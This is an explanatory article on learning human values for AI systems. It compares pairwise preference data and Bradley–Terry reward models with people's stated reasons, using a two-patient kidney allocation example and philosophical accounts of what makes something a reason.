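# Learning human values from the reasons people state, and combining those reasons when people disagree

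## What reasons and preferences are, and how machines learn from them

Value learning is the task of inferring what people value from data about them, so that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can act on it. The data may be people's actions, their choices between two options, or the reasons they give for either. Choices have been used the most so far. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model to give answers like the chosen ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe this reliance on preferences as dominant in both the theory and the practice of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values.

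Nate Soares gave an early statement of the problem in a January 2015 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI. Soares writes in the abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that a superintelligent machine would act as its programmers had specified, but the specification might fit their intentions poorly. He therefore discusses systems that learn what to value, including some that learn from labelled training data.

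Researchers now also use "value learning" in narrower senses. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it means learning explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates value learning from "value inference", which means finding the values relevant to a society, estimating how each member ranks them, and merging those rankings into one for the whole society. The broad sense of value learning covers all of these tasks, since a system that acts for many people has to perform each of them somehow.

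### Preferences and pairwise choices

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. Someone who prefers tea to coffee may still dislike both. The ranking does not include the person's reasons for it. Economists and decision theorists usually add two formal properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. They are transitive if someone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z.

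Real people's preferences can lack both properties. The encyclopedia's example of incompleteness is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the death of one particular friend or of two particular acquaintances. If a survey offers her only those two options, it will still record an answer that looks like a ranking.

A choice is therefore not quite the same as a preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping all reference to mental states. Economists have mostly not gone that far, but inferring preferences from choices remains standard practice, and machine learning has inherited it.

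A choice is usually recorded as a context, the option the person chose and the option she rejected. For a language model, the context is a user's request and the options are two answers. This format is appealing because people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. Pairwise comparisons remain common, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a dataset may also contain ratings or written critiques. The same work cautions against treating the labels as ground truth. People make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and a labeller may favour an answer because it is long, or because it sounds confident even though it is wrong.

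To turn such records into something a machine can use, researchers fit a statistical model to them, most often the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score, s, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1+exp(-(s_A - s_B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. It is about 73 per cent if A leads by one point, 88 per cent if A leads by two, and 95 per cent if A leads by three. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

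With language models, a neural network called a reward model computes the score from the request and the answer, and developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Other methods, many of which use the same formula, skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. Because only differences between scores are meaningful, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons outside its training data, and advises against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

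The formula also follows from a common picture of a person who chooses well but makes mistakes. Under "Boltzmann rationality", as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present it, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility for the chooser and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. With only two options the probability of choosing A is

exp(βU_A) / (exp(βU_A) + exp(βU_B))

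and dividing top and bottom by exp(βU_A) gives the Bradley–Terry formula with s = βU. At β = 0 the person in effect tosses a coin. As β grows she approaches someone who always takes the better option. On this reading the scores are utilities, and whatever they fail to predict is noise.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula relies on several assumptions that real data often violate. One number per option must capture everything that matters to the choice, and only the difference between the numbers may affect the probability. Preferences must be transitive, and comparisons must be independent of one another and of who is choosing.

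Giving each option a single number implies that odds multiply. If people choose A over B three times as often as B over A, and B over C twice as often as C over B, they must choose A over C six times as often as C over A. A single number also rules out cycles. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes someone comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball, and in each comparison she finds the two boxes equally attractive in the other two colours. No three numbers can reproduce this pattern, because the first box's number would have to be higher than itself.

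Training produces scores even when the model's assumptions are false. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model can represent the data exactly if, given the context, the winning and losing options arise independently of each other, as they would if one program wrote good answers and another wrote bad ones. When no set of scores can represent the data exactly, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones, on average over the pairs that people compared. So the fact that a trained system assigns scores is no evidence that the people behind the data had anything like a single scale in mind.

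Suppose that preferences depend on context that the learner does not see, and that the compared pairs are drawn uniformly. The fitted scores then rank the options by their average probability of winning a comparison (their Borda count), not by expected utility, according to a theorem from earlier work cited in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026).

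### Reasons

A reason is "a consideration that counts in favour of" something, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon puts it. That something can be a belief or a feeling, but here it will mostly be an action. For example, if a person has swallowed a lethal poison, that is a reason for the paramedics to give her an antidote (the example comes from an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*). Most philosophers hold that such considerations are facts, but they disagree about what makes a fact count in favour of something.

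The reason that favours an action can differ from the reason someone acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, a consideration that counts in favour of the action whether or not anyone acts on it. But the Chancellor introduces the tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit is her motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which she acts, and it doesn't count in favour of the tax as public policy.

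At a press conference, a reporter asks the Chancellor why she is imposing the tax, and she answers that it will pay for new schools. This is her stated reason, the one she gives when asked why. If the revenue will barely cover the cost of collecting the tax, her claim is false, and her stated reason is neither the consideration that moved her nor one that counts in favour of the tax.

If she had mentioned child obesity, she would have stated a good normative reason, but not the one she acted on. A machine that learned from that answer would learn something true about sugar taxes, but it would be wrong about her motives if it took the answer as a report of them. When people call a stated reason "accurate", they may mean either that it really counts in favour of the action or that it moved the speaker.

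A motivating reason does not have to be a fact. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity, but she has been faithful. Philosophers use the term "explanatory reason" for whatever explains an action, such as Othello's jealousy or his false belief. His jealousy helps explain the murder, but he does not see it as counting in favour of killing her.

### Two patients and one kidney

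Choosing which patient receives a scarce organ has become a standard test case for learning moral judgments. The stakes are high and easy to grasp. According to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a transplant typically gives the recipient decades of life. The other patient keeps waiting and may die before another kidney becomes available. In the survey reported in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), 289 people each judged all 28 pairings of eight fictional patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave more than 400 people 60 pairs in each of several sessions, and described each patient by eight features. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed twenty members of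 the American public and asked them to explain their choices.

A simplified case in the style of these studies has one available kidney and two patients, who are alike except in three respects:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 20 | 10 |
| Years already spent on the waiting list | 2 | 7 |
| Dependants | none | two |

One reason to give the kidney to B is that B has waited seven years and A only two, and a reason to give it to A is that A would gain ten more years of life than B. Philosophers call each of these a pro tanto reason, meaning that it favours an option to some extent but other reasons may still defeat it. The verdict is the overall judgment about what to do after considering the reasons, for instance that B should have the kidney. Someone can agree that B's long wait counts in B's favour and still reach the verdict that A should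 have it.

A value is more general than a reason or a preference. It is something a person considers worth promoting or respecting across many situations, such as fairness or saving lives, and it underlies the reasons she sees in a particular case. A principle is a general rule about what to do or what to take into account, such as the rule that among patients with similar medical prospects, the one who has waited longest goes first. Someone who values fairness might adopt that principle, but she could also reject it, perhaps because some patients reach the list later than others through no fault of their own.

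The interviews show why it is useful to distinguish reasons from values. Most of the twenty participants thought that time on the waiting list mattered and could cite B's seven-year wait as a reason, but they differed about why it mattered. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need. Others associated it with years of suffering on dialysis, the treatment that filters a patient's blood when the kidneys fail. Others thought it was a matter of fairness to those who had waited longest.

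Suppose now that a participant chooses B. The record contains the description of the two patients and the fact that she chose B over A. To learn from it, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues give each patient a score that is a weighted sum of his or her features, so that the Bradley–Terry formula applies to the differences between the patients. In the present case, with w for the weight the participant gives to each feature, that yields

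s_A - s_B = 10·w_life - 5·w_wait - 2·w_dependants

Her choice is evidence that this quantity is negative, meaning that B's five extra years of waiting and two dependants together matter more to her than A's ten extra years of life. It is not proof, because the formula allows for mistakes, and many different sets of weights would fit her choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models, which is that training reproduces the label without capturing which features decided it.

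If the participant adds "B has waited longer", she identifies one of the three differences as counting in B's favour, which her choice alone did not do. But she doesn't say how much the wait counts, so we can't tell whether she would still choose B if A stood to gain thirty years. She may also have been thinking of the dependants. Nor do we know whether the wait matters to her because of urgency, suffering or fairness, and this can affect other cases. The interviewers had told participants that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and several of those who mentioned suffering counted waiting time only within that range. Someone who reasons this way would count B's wait because it has passed five years, but would see no reason to favour a patient who had waited four years over one who had waited two. Like the Chancellor's answer, the participant's sentence is also only a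 stated reason, which may not be the consideration that moved her.

Whether an AI system should learn from sentences like this one depends on three questions. Are stated reasons a better target for value learning than preferences, in that they change less over time and reflect a person's values more accurately? How do reasons conflict within a single judgment, as A's additional years of life conflict with B's longer wait? And how can a procedure combine people's reasons if one person cites the wait, another the dependants and a third the years of life? A vote between A and B would count only their verdicts.

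## How a preference depends on the reasons behind it

The case for learning from reasons is that people form preferences out of reasons, and quite different sets of reasons can produce the same preference. When the options change, those sets may lead to different choices. A system trained only on choices can therefore fit all its data and still predict the next choice wrongly. A system that learns from stated reasons must also assume that people report their reasons accurately, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

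### Where preferences come from

The preferences people express depend a good deal on how a researcher asks about them, which would not happen if preferences were stored rankings that a choice simply revealed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys the evidence. In a classic finding by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the probabilities are identical. Answers also depend on whether people have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Choosing can itself change a preference, because people often value an option more after picking it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

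These results support the view that people often construct a preference while answering, but they are weaker evidence that people construct it from reasons. A 90 per cent chance of survival and a 10 per cent chance of death are the same fact, so changing the wording gave people no new reason to choose the treatment. If the wording of a question can shift a choice, it can presumably also shift the reason someone gives for it.

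Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the stronger claim that preferences are "derivative", since people arrive at them from values and reasons. They model a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. In the kidney case, someone would first evaluate the two patients separately under each value she cares about. A ranks higher on medical benefit, and B on fairness and on concern for dependants. She then commensurates these evaluations by weighing them against one another and, if she can, reaching an overall ranking. Finally, she decides, here by picking the patient who ranks higher overall. A record of her choice contains only the result of the last stage.

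Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that people sometimes skip some of the three stages. Someone may act from habit, having done the evaluating long ago, and an observer can still use her values to make sense of the habit. This is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test, because even a choice that shows no sign of evaluation is compatible with it.

They conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems with a broad scope. In narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to trade their values off against one another, so a learned score can work well enough. They make an exception for moral dilemmas, which would include a choice between two patients even though that choice is narrow. They propose instead to target normative standards that suit the system's social role and that the people affected would negotiate. So one can accept their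 account of where preferences come from and still deny that a machine should learn each individual's reasons.

Much of the field does not draw these distinctions. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values and used "preferences" in their place, which the reviewers think risks reducing complex, culturally situated ideas to binary choices. The review builds on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique, so it did not identify the problem independently, and it examines what researchers mean by values, not how well their systems perform. Still, it suggests that many researchers took preferences as the target without arguing for that choice.

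### The same choice for different reasons

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), which uses annotators' stated reasons to draft principles for AI systems, gives a small example of what a choice can leave out. The example comes from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators compared AI answers and wrote down their reasons. A user had written the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer apologised for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asked the user to rephrase the concern in English. The other, longer answer identified "flurk" and "glooben" as the unfamiliar words and asked for more context. The annotator preferred the longer answer.

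The annotator said they preferred the longer answer because of its tone. The shorter one came across as "a little snarky", and its request for English seemed dismissive, whereas the longer one was more open to the playful spirit of the message. Without that explanation, the obvious guess would be that the longer answer won because it was more complete and more precise about what was unclear. Bell and colleagues conclude that a preference annotation doesn't determine the principle behind it, since it may rest on any of several unrelated or even conflicting reasons.

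In another HelpSteer2 comparison from the same paper, a user asks the model to act as an explainer and go into depth about a topic. Both answers ask which topic, but one also sets out a plan, with simple language, analogies and a summary at the end. The annotator again preferred the longer answer, this time for its detailed plan and clarity. The more detailed answer won both comparisons, so a learner given only the labels could reasonably conclude that annotators like detail, even though detail was the reason in only one of them.

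Suppose the next comparison is between a long, sneering answer and a short, friendly one. A system that has learned to favour detail picks the sneering answer, but the annotator who objected to snark presumably would not. Bell and colleagues chose the "flurk" example to illustrate this problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. A large dataset will contain some pairs in which the more detailed answer is not also the friendlier one, and those pairs would partly correct the mistake.

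### A fixed weighing relation

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, give the dependence of preferences on reasons an exact form. In any situation, a person attends to some properties of the options and ignores others. The properties that affect her preferences are her motivating reasons, or in the authors' other phrase, the "motivationally salient" properties. Call this set M. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties against one another. For any two options x and y,

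x ≿_M y exactly when {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}

The left side means that she weakly prefers x to y (likes x at least as much) when M is salient. The right side means that the salient properties of x, taken together, rank at least as high as those of y. M can change between situations, but the weighing relation stays fixed. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) gives the example of someone who used to choose food for its rich taste but, after suffering from gallstones, considers only whether it is healthy.

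In the kidney case, take three properties: a large gain in life, which only A has, and a long wait and dependants, which only B has. Suppose that the person ranks the sets of properties like this, with { } for having none of them:

{long wait, dependants} > {large gain} > {long wait} > {dependants} > { }

At first, the only properties salient to her are A's large gain in life and B's long wait, so she prefers A. Then B's dependants also become salient, perhaps because someone mentions them, although she may have known about them all along. A long wait and dependants together outrank a large gain, so she now prefers B, even though her weighing relation has not changed.

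The model also shows that different sets of reasons can lead to the same choice, so a choice alone may not reveal the reasons behind it. A further patient, C, is just like B but has no dependants. The table gives the preferences of five people who share the weighing relation above and differ only in what is salient to them.

| Salient properties | A or B? | A or C? | B or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, long wait | A | A | Indifferent |
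| Large gain, long wait, dependants | B | A | B |
| Long wait | B | C | Indifferent |
| Long wait, dependants | B | C | B |
| Dependants | B | Indifferent | B |

Four of the five choose B over A, and a learner given only this choice could not tell them apart. But between A and C, one of the four prefers A, two prefer C, and one doesn't mind. The learner would have to make the same prediction for all four, so it would be wrong about some of them.

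Dietrich and List prove that, given a technical assumption about which sets of reasons can motivate someone, a person's preferences can all be represented by one fixed weighing relation if and only if they satisfy two conditions. The first is that she is indifferent between options with the same salient properties. The second is that her preference between two options does not change when additional properties become salient, provided neither option has them. For example, if neither A nor B has ever donated an organ, starting to care about past donations should not alter how she ranks them.

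The proof doesn't show whether real people satisfy them, which is an empirical question. Dietrich and List argue that even a modest restriction makes the model testable, in reply to the suspicion that it can explain any choice if one is free to decide afterwards what was salient. Suppose that at most three properties can be salient at once. Each option has or lacks each of them, which allows at most 2³ = 8 combinations, so a person in a given state of mind can place the options on at most eight levels of preference. If she consistently distinguishes nine, either the model or the restriction is wrong.

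The model implies stability only for a person's weighing relation, which is how she would rank whole sets of considerations, and she may not have direct access to it. The considerations she can mention when asked to explain a preference are more likely to be the salient properties, which vary. This is awkward for value learning, because the model does not imply that a reason she gives on one occasion is more stable than her preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume even less stability, since in their account the commensuration of values also depends on context.

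A property can predict someone's preference without being her reason for it. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, where the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. If the model treats cup colour as the only salient property, it still predicts her preference correctly. Defining the salient properties as the person's reasons would rule this out, but then the model would presuppose reasons and couldn't explain what they are. This is a practical problem for a machine, which cannot tell from her choices alone that colour is irrelevant.

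Schwarz also notes that rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, although people care about staying dry. The rain matters only because it affects whether the umbrella will keep them dry. Similarly, a long wait for a kidney may matter to some people only as a sign of urgent need, while others may think it matters in itself because they see it as a question of fairness.

### Can a utility function do the same work?

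A defender of preferences can reply that none of this requires giving them up. A utility function, which assigns a number to each option, can take into account every feature of the patients and the context, including which properties are salient. In Dietrich and List's model, a person's preferences are complete and transitive as long as the salient properties stay the same. So for any finite set of options, some function u(x, M) of the option x and the set of salient properties M reproduces all the person's preferences. It gives A the higher number when only the gain and the wait are salient, and B when dependants are salient too.

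A utility function that takes a person's state of mind as an input can represent her preferences even when the weighing relation is circular. Dietrich and List describe a buyer and three cars, each of which has two of the properties fast, big and environmentally friendly. Speed outweighs size when those two are salient, size outweighs environmental friendliness when those two are, and environmental friendliness outweighs speed when those two are. No assignment of one number to each property could produce this pattern. But the buyer still ranks the cars consistently in each state of mind, so such a function can represent her preferences.

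Schwarz regards the whole theory as a rebranded and somewhat more flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method for scoring options by their combinations of properties, but he doesn't object to it for that reason. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) themselves extend the theory to properties that relate an option to its context. The dispute is therefore not about what a utility function can represent.

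Economists can also keep preferences fixed by describing the outcomes more finely and treating every change of preference as a response to new information. Dietrich and List object that the person would then need to have given every relevant outcome a probability in advance, so she could never have been unaware of one. They also describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. He foresees a change in what will motivate him without expecting any new information. These are good objections to explaining every change of preference by new information, but they don't apply to a utility function that includes the context.

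The defender can add that a learner may ask about more than one pair. No two rows of the table above agree in all three columns, so three comparisons are enough to tell the five people apart. They would not be enough for everyone, since a person to whom only the large gain was salient would give the same answers as the person in the first row. But this works only because the learner already knows the weighing relation and has a short list of candidate properties, and because nobody makes mistakes. No one has such a list for the answers about the "flurk". The questions may also change what they are meant to measure, since asking someone to choose between B and C, who differ only in dependants, could easily make dependants salient.

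A richer utility function is also harder to identify from a person's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that ranks apples above oranges could explain these purchases, but so could one that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence. The second function fits perfectly but is useless for predicting what she will buy next.

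### Values that behaviour cannot identify

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann published a more general result, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, showing that a learner can't infer what a person values from what she does without assuming something about how well she acts on her values. In the Boltzmann formula, the probability of a choice depends on the person's reliability β and her utility U only through their product, βU. Reversing the signs of both leaves the product unchanged, so someone who wants the opposite of what we thought, and who reliably picks what she considers the worse option, would behave in exactly the same way. A person who gives the kidney to B might favour B, or she might favour A and systematically act against her own judgment. Collecting more of her choices does not help, because each choice has the same probability under both hypotheses.

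Nobody believes the second hypothesis, but the choices alone give no grounds for rejecting it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that favouring simpler models of human decision-making is not enough to exclude such hypotheses. In this example, the second hypothesis only adds two minus signs, which hardly make the model more complicated. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. This assumption allows for mistakes, but it gives the learner a reason to discount hypotheses in which people systematically act against their own preferences.

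The result undermines inferred reasons as much as inferred preferences. To learn someone's reasons from her choices, a learner has to infer what was salient to her, how she weighs it, and how reliably she acts on that weighing. If we reverse her weighing relation and suppose that she always picks the lower-ranked option, we predict the same choices. Inferring reasons from choices therefore does nothing to solve the problem, and it adds unknowns.

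Stated reasons are a different kind of evidence from choices. If the person who chose B adds "B has waited longer", she could still have wanted A to have the kidney, but only if both her choice and her words went against what she wanted. This remains possible, because speech is behaviour too, and a learner has to assume something about how it relates to what people think. But we assume in every conversation that people mostly mean what they say, and this assumption is partly testable. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest changing the features that people say mattered to them and checking whether their choices change accordingly.

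### When two systems predict equally well

So far the argument for reasons has been that they help a system predict choices in new cases. Keswani and colleagues give a different argument, that when the stakes are high, many people want an AI system that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that can faithfully explain its reasoning. If so, reasons would matter even if a system trained only on choices never made a wrong prediction.

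To test whether people want this, they recruited 150 Americans through the survey platform Prolific and excluded eight who were unusually fast or slow. The participants read about three kinds of AI. "Process-Hidden AI" could not accurately explain how it reached its decisions. "Machine-Reasoning AI" gave accurate explanations, but its reasoning could feel foreign. "Human-Reasoning AI" also gave accurate explanations, and it was designed to approach problems as a thoughtful, informed person would. The participants had to assume that all three were equally accurate.

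In the survey, 86.6 per cent of respondents could imagine at least one scenario in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI. But a statistically significant majority preferred it in only five of sixteen specific domains, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation and eligibility for bail. Respondents preferred Machine-Reasoning AI for troubleshooting software and flagging fraudulent card payments.

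The participants also imagined being a hospital administrator who uses AI to allocate kidneys. Most considered accuracy essential. Over a quarter considered it essential that the AI "makes decisions similarly to how you would with sufficient time and information", and about another quarter found this very desirable. This similarity affected their trust slightly more in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones, by 0.37 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The difference for an easily understandable explanation was 0.80.

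The survey is good evidence that some people care how a decision is made and not only what it is. It is weaker evidence that they want an AI to copy their own reasons. The descriptions may have pushed people towards Human-Reasoning AI, because "thoughtful" and "informed" are more flattering words than "foreign". A thoughtful, informed person also may not be much like the respondent.

A system built to reason like its user will also encounter users whose choices conflict with their stated reasons. Keswani and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but strongly favours degrees from elite universities. They suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decision. A kidney administrator might similarly say that dependants should not count, yet keep choosing patients who have them. With enough data, a system might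 learn that dependants motivate her choices, but not whether they should. Dietrich and List's model lets one compare the properties that motivate a person with those that should, but the latter have to come from a moral theory, which the model does not supply.

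## What makes a consideration a reason

Philosophers who agree that B's seven-year wait is a reason to give B the kidney can still disagree about what makes it one. Some think it depends on what the person choosing wants, and others deny this. Still others think that people construct reasons, or that they express plans when they talk about reasons. This dispute matters to anyone building a value learner because it affects what a stated reason is evidence of, what it means for a stated reason to be mistaken, and whether two people who give opposing reasons can both be right.

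### Reasons that depend on what a person wants

On desire-based accounts, a consideration is a reason for someone because of what she wants or cares about. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) distinguishes two readings of the sentence "she has a reason to do this". On the internal reading, the sentence is true only if the action would serve some motive she has, while on the external reading it can be true whatever her motives are. Williams thinks that only internal claims about reasons are ever true.

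Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. The man thinks he has a reason to mix the liquid with tonic and drink it. Williams says he has none, since drinking it would not get him what he wants. If he does drink it, his desire and his false belief explain why, so he has a motivating reason but not a normative one.

For Williams, a person's "subjective motivational set" includes her loyalties, emotional reactions and projects as well as her desires, and none of these has to be selfish. Deliberation can change the set. Someone who imagines an outcome more vividly may stop wanting it, and someone who works out how to combine two aims may find a reason she had not noticed. So people can be wrong about their reasons, and can have reasons they don't know about.

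Williams's argument against external reasons concerns Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and Williams asks whether the family tradition could still be a reason for him to enlist. Williams holds that a reason must be able to explain someone's acting on it, and the tradition alone could not explain anything Owen does, because it doesn't move him. He might enlist if he came to believe that the tradition was a reason. But for his family to have been right, he would have to reach that belief by deliberating correctly, not just by being swayed by their rhetoric. Deliberation has to start from motives he already has, so if it can lead him to enlist, he had an internal reason all along. Williams sees no other rational way for Owen to reach the belief.

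According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the debate, the weakest point of this argument, on one reading, is the assumption that a reason is a kind of explanation of action. A reason to enlist might instead explain why enlisting would be good, which need not depend on whether anything could move Owen to enlist. The argument also applies to prudence as well as family pride. According to the encyclopedia entry *Internal and external reasons* (Harrison and Craig, 1998), Williams thinks that a person has reason to care about her distant future as much as her near future only if she has a prudent psychology.

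Mark Schroeder defends a different desire-based account in his book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (Schroeder 2010) introduces it with two people invited to the same party. Ronnie likes to dance and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go, but not for Bradley. Ronnie's desire explains why this fact is a reason for him, but Schroeder treats the desire as a background condition, not as part of the reason. This fits how people talk, since an administrator who explains her choice by saying "B has waited longer" doesn't usually add that she wants to be fair.

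A standard objection to desire-based accounts is that they allow too few reasons, since someone who cared nothing for other people would have no reason to treat them decently. Schroeder says that an action promotes a desire if it makes the desired thing even slightly more likely. McPherson explains in *Hypotheticalism* that, with such a loose standard, every possible agent should have some desire that supports the reason to treat others decently, even if they don't all have the same one. Schroeder also denies that the strength of a desire limits the weight of the reason it supports.

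In a review of Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, David Sobel points out that, on Schroeder's view, people have reasons to do almost anything. A car contains some nutrients, so its owner has a reason to eat it. Schroeder accepts this, but says the reason is too small to be worth mentioning. Sobel's more serious complaint is that if the strength of a desire doesn't determine how much a reason weighs, a person's desires hardly help her decide what to do when her reasons conflict.

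If reasons depend on desires, an administrator who says "B has waited longer" suggests that she has some concern, such as fairness, that choosing B would serve. She is mistaken if B has not waited longer, or if the wait has no bearing on anything she cares about. For example, she may care only about urgency and wrongly believe that patients who have waited longer are in more urgent need. Another administrator who sees no reason to favour the longer wait may have different concerns, in which case neither of them is wrong. Schroeder thinks that some reasons are reasons for everyone, so his view leaves more room for error here than Williams's does.

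### Reasons that do not depend on desire

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon explains desire in terms of apparent reasons, rather than the reverse. He argues that to want something, in the ordinary sense, is largely to have one's attention drawn to considerations that seem to favour it. Someone who wants a drink, for example, keeps thinking of how pleasant it would be. The pleasure may be a reason to have the drink, but wanting it is not an additional reason. Scanlon doesn't try to define "counting in favour of" in terms of anything more basic.

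Derek Parfit holds a similar view. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he says that most good reasons for acting come from our reasons for having our desires, not from the desires themselves. He describes an imaginary man who cares equally about every day of his future except Tuesdays, which don't matter to him until they arrive. Given a choice between mild pain on Monday or Wednesday and agony on Tuesday, the man chooses the agony. Parfit thinks he is irrational, because the agony will be much worse, which is a reason not to prefer it, and its falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

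Parfit later developed a more general "Agony Argument", which Sobel sets out and tries to answer in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011). Its premise is that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony. But someone might deliberate as well as possible and still have no desire now to avoid it. Desire-based accounts then imply that he has no reason to avoid it, so Parfit concludes that they are false. Even if nothing counts as agony unless the person wants it to stop, he will have that desire only once the agony begins, so it can't give him a reason now.

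Sobel accepts that we have reasons to avoid future agony, but thinks desire-based accounts can explain them. He says that most people who neglect a future pain fail to imagine it properly, and that an accurate impression of it would probably change their minds. For anyone whose mind would not change, he adds a "Reasons Transfer Principle", which says that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. Parfit would presumably object that this principle is independent of desire. Sobel replies that the principle gives no guidance until the person cares about something, so her concerns still determine all her ultimate aims.

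The reply is convincing about agony, where a person's present values rarely conflict with her later ones. It is harder to apply to someone who knows she will become cruel and want to torture people. Sobel sets such cases aside and admits that his principle is vague. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, had already argued that a person who will have a reason later may not have it now, since a reason that depends on an aim can begin and end with that aim. A system that plans years ahead for someone would need to settle whether her future reasons count now, at least if it predicted that her concerns would change.

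According to Scanlon and Parfit, someone who gives a reason expresses a belief about what counts in favour of an action, much as a witness expresses a belief about what happened. Her statement is good evidence that the wait favours B only if she is a good judge of reasons. She can be sincere, well informed and consistent but still mistaken, and Parfit thinks this would be true of the man who ignores Tuesdays. If one administrator says that the wait counts in B's favour and another denies it, at least one of them is wrong.

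People can differ without disagreeing, though. Parfit calls a reason "agent-relative" if it can be a reason for one person without being a reason for others. B's sister may have a reason to help B that the administrator lacks. Parfit also thinks that we have no reasons to like or dislike sensations as we do, so one person can like the taste of coffee and another dislike it without either making a mistake.

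In the interview, Parfit says that independent truths about reasons are no stranger than reasons for belief, which we would also have to give up if we found such truths too odd to accept. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that no such truths could exist, but it doesn't explain how anyone could find out what they are, or how a machine could tell which of two people to believe when they disagree about reasons.

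### Reasons that people construct

Constructivists think that truths about reasons follow from the standpoint of someone who already values something. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from people's ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, a person needs a "practical identity", a description under which she values herself, such as being a doctor or a mother. She could give up most of these identities, but she needs some identity because she is a reflective human being. Korsgaard argues that valuing any of them therefore commits her to valuing her own humanity, and so other people's. Critics doubt the last step, since a person might value her humanity only because it is hers.

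Sharon Street agrees that reasons depend on a standpoint, but she doesn't think that every standpoint leads to concern for others. In her view, a person's reasons follow from that person's own values, by the standards those values set. In an influential 2006 paper, Street uses evolution to argue against accounts like Parfit's. Natural selection has had a large influence on what people value. If truths about reasons are independent of our values, then selection either had nothing to do with those truths or favoured ancestors who could detect them. In the first case, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched the truths. Street thinks the second explanation is poor science. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving descendants, and this explains why people value their children whether or not there is an independent reason to do so.

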